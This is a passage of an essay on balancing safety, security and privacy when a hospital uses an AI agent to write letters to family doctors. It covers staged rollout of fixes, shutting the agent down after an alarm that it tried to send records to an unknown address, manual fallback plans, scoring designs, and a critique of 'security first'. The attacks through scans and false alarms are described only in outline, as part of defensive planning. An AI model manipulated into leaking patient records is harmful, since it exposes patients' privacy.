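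Suppose also that the flaw exposes two patients a day, and that one untested update in 20 causes a fault that harms 100 patients before anyone notices. Waiting two weeks would expose 28 patients, while updating at once would harm five on average. Updating at once would affect fewer patients but could harm them more seriously, because they might get the wrong medicine, while the 28 would lose some privacy.

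That same day, the hospital can stop the agent from reading scans, which avoids both outcomes. If 40 letters a day depend on scans and each takes staff ten extra minutes, the extra work comes to just under seven hours a day until the tests are finished.

This suggests that a builder can release a change within hours if it only takes an ability away from the agent, after a short check that letters still go out. A new model would have to pass the full tests, then run beside the old one without sending anything, and then handle a small share of the letters while the old version stays ready. The builder would decide whether to switch by comparing the two models on the same patients, including how often doctors had to correct each one.

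The US Food and Drug Administration already allows something similar for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can get certain future changes approved in advance, together with the method for testing them.

The AI Act may give a private hospital an incentive to put off a redesign that its patients need. According to Legal 500, high-risk systems in use before the deadline generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A separate rule applies to public authorities.

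As long as the agent can't read scans, a tired employee may overlook something in one. The same trick might also work through other routes, such as typed referrals, so the hospital has to test those routes before relying on the restriction.

### Shut down or keep working?

Suppose an alarm shows that the agent has tried to send records to an unknown address. Shutting the agent down protects the patients' privacy, but a family doctor who gets no letter may not learn that the hospital has stopped a patient's blood thinner.

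MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from NIST workshop participants that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Software should therefore take the first step in an incident by automatically cutting the agent's connections, and only a person should be able to restore them.

The hospital can then continue the service without the agent. If 40 of the day's 400 letters are urgent and each letter takes 15 minutes, doctors can write the urgent ones in ten hours of combined work. Writing all 400 would take 100 hours, so the other 360 have to wait, and the backlog reaches 1,080 after three days.

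If the attacker only got in through scans, the hospital can restart the agent without scans. If he may have altered patient records, the agent has to stay off, and the doctors writing letters by hand need to confirm doses with the pharmacy or the patient.

An attacker could also set off false alarms on purpose to keep the agent offline. The manual plan limits the damage only if it works, so the hospital should rehearse it and time how long staff take to find and write the urgent letters. It could also ask doctors to review a sample of the letters marked "not urgent" and judge whether a three-day delay would have hurt anyone. If they find several letters where it would have, the hospital needs more staff for the manual plan or a stricter way to pick out urgent letters.

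### Minimum levels, weighted scores and rankings

In these three cases, the hospital found a design that served both aims reasonably well. Sometimes it has to choose between designs that are good at different things. It could give each design a score out of 100 for each aim and calculate a weighted average:

| | Weight | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 40% | 95 | 80 |
| Security | 30% | 95 | 75 |
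| Privacy | 30% | 40 | 75 |
| **Weighted score** | | **78.5** | **77.0** |
| Letters that reveal something they shouldn't | | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

Design A wins, although it would reveal something it shouldn't in four letters a day, compared with about one letter every 25 days for Design B.

If privacy's weight rises to 33% and the other two shrink in proportion, Design B comes out narrowly ahead. So the choice depends on three percentage points that nobody can measure. The new weight doesn't solve the problem either, because one more point for safety would put Design A ahead again, even though it would still have the same leak.

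A fixed minimum stops high scores on some requirements from making up for a failure on another. If the hospital rejects any design that reveals too much in more than one of every 5,000 letters, it must reject Design A, whatever its other scores. NIST's framework supports this approach by describing trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", though it also discusses balancing them. Legal duties work in much the same way, since a hospital can't use accurate doses to excuse unlawful disclosures.

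Minimum levels have drawbacks too. Somebody has to justify choosing one in 5,000 over one in 4,000, and a builder may stop improving a system once it passes. If no design meets every minimum, the hospital should give the agent a smaller task, such as letters from the fracture clinic only, or do without it. If the hospital relaxes a minimum instead, it should say who accepted the extra risk and why.

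Once minimum levels have ruled out the unacceptable designs, a score helps a builder choose among the rest. It can also help with budgets. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on expressing cybersecurity, privacy and other technology risks in comparable terms, including money, so that executives can divide resources among them. But once a privacy failure has a price, a large enough saving elsewhere can seem to justify it, so the minimum levels have to apply first.

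The third option is to rank one aim first and use the others only to break ties. If security ranks first, Design A wins again. A design that scored 96 for security and only 10 for privacy would beat Design A.

### Should security come first?

Tallam (2025) argues in *Security-First AI* that security is the foundation for the other aims. An attacker who can manipulate the hospital's agent can make it write dangerous letters, however carefully its developers trained it to be safe. Information published to make a system accountable may also help attackers find its weaknesses. Tallam therefore wants builders to deal with security from the start.

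One objection is that a perfectly secure agent can still write 50 milligrams instead of 5. MeriTalk makes the same point about AI incidents in general, and reports that NIST is considering separate guidance for attacks and for harm from misuse or malfunction. Another objection is that security measures can do harm. Adversarial training can expose training data, and an agent that shuts down at every odd-looking scan will delay letters that patients need.

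Tallam could reply that a broad view of security already covers much of this, since the paper counts membership inference as a security threat and differential privacy as a defence. But the more the term covers, the less "security first" helps with a decision. Keeping a year of full logs helps the hospital investigate an attack, and deleting them after 30 days leaves less for a thief to steal. Both are security measures, so the hospital can't choose between them by putting security first.

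Tallam's argument is convincing about timing. The address rule and the access limits have to work before the first letter goes out, because the other safeguards depend on them. The argument also supports a high minimum level of security, but it doesn't show that, once that minimum is met, a small gain in security is worth a large loss of safety or privacy.
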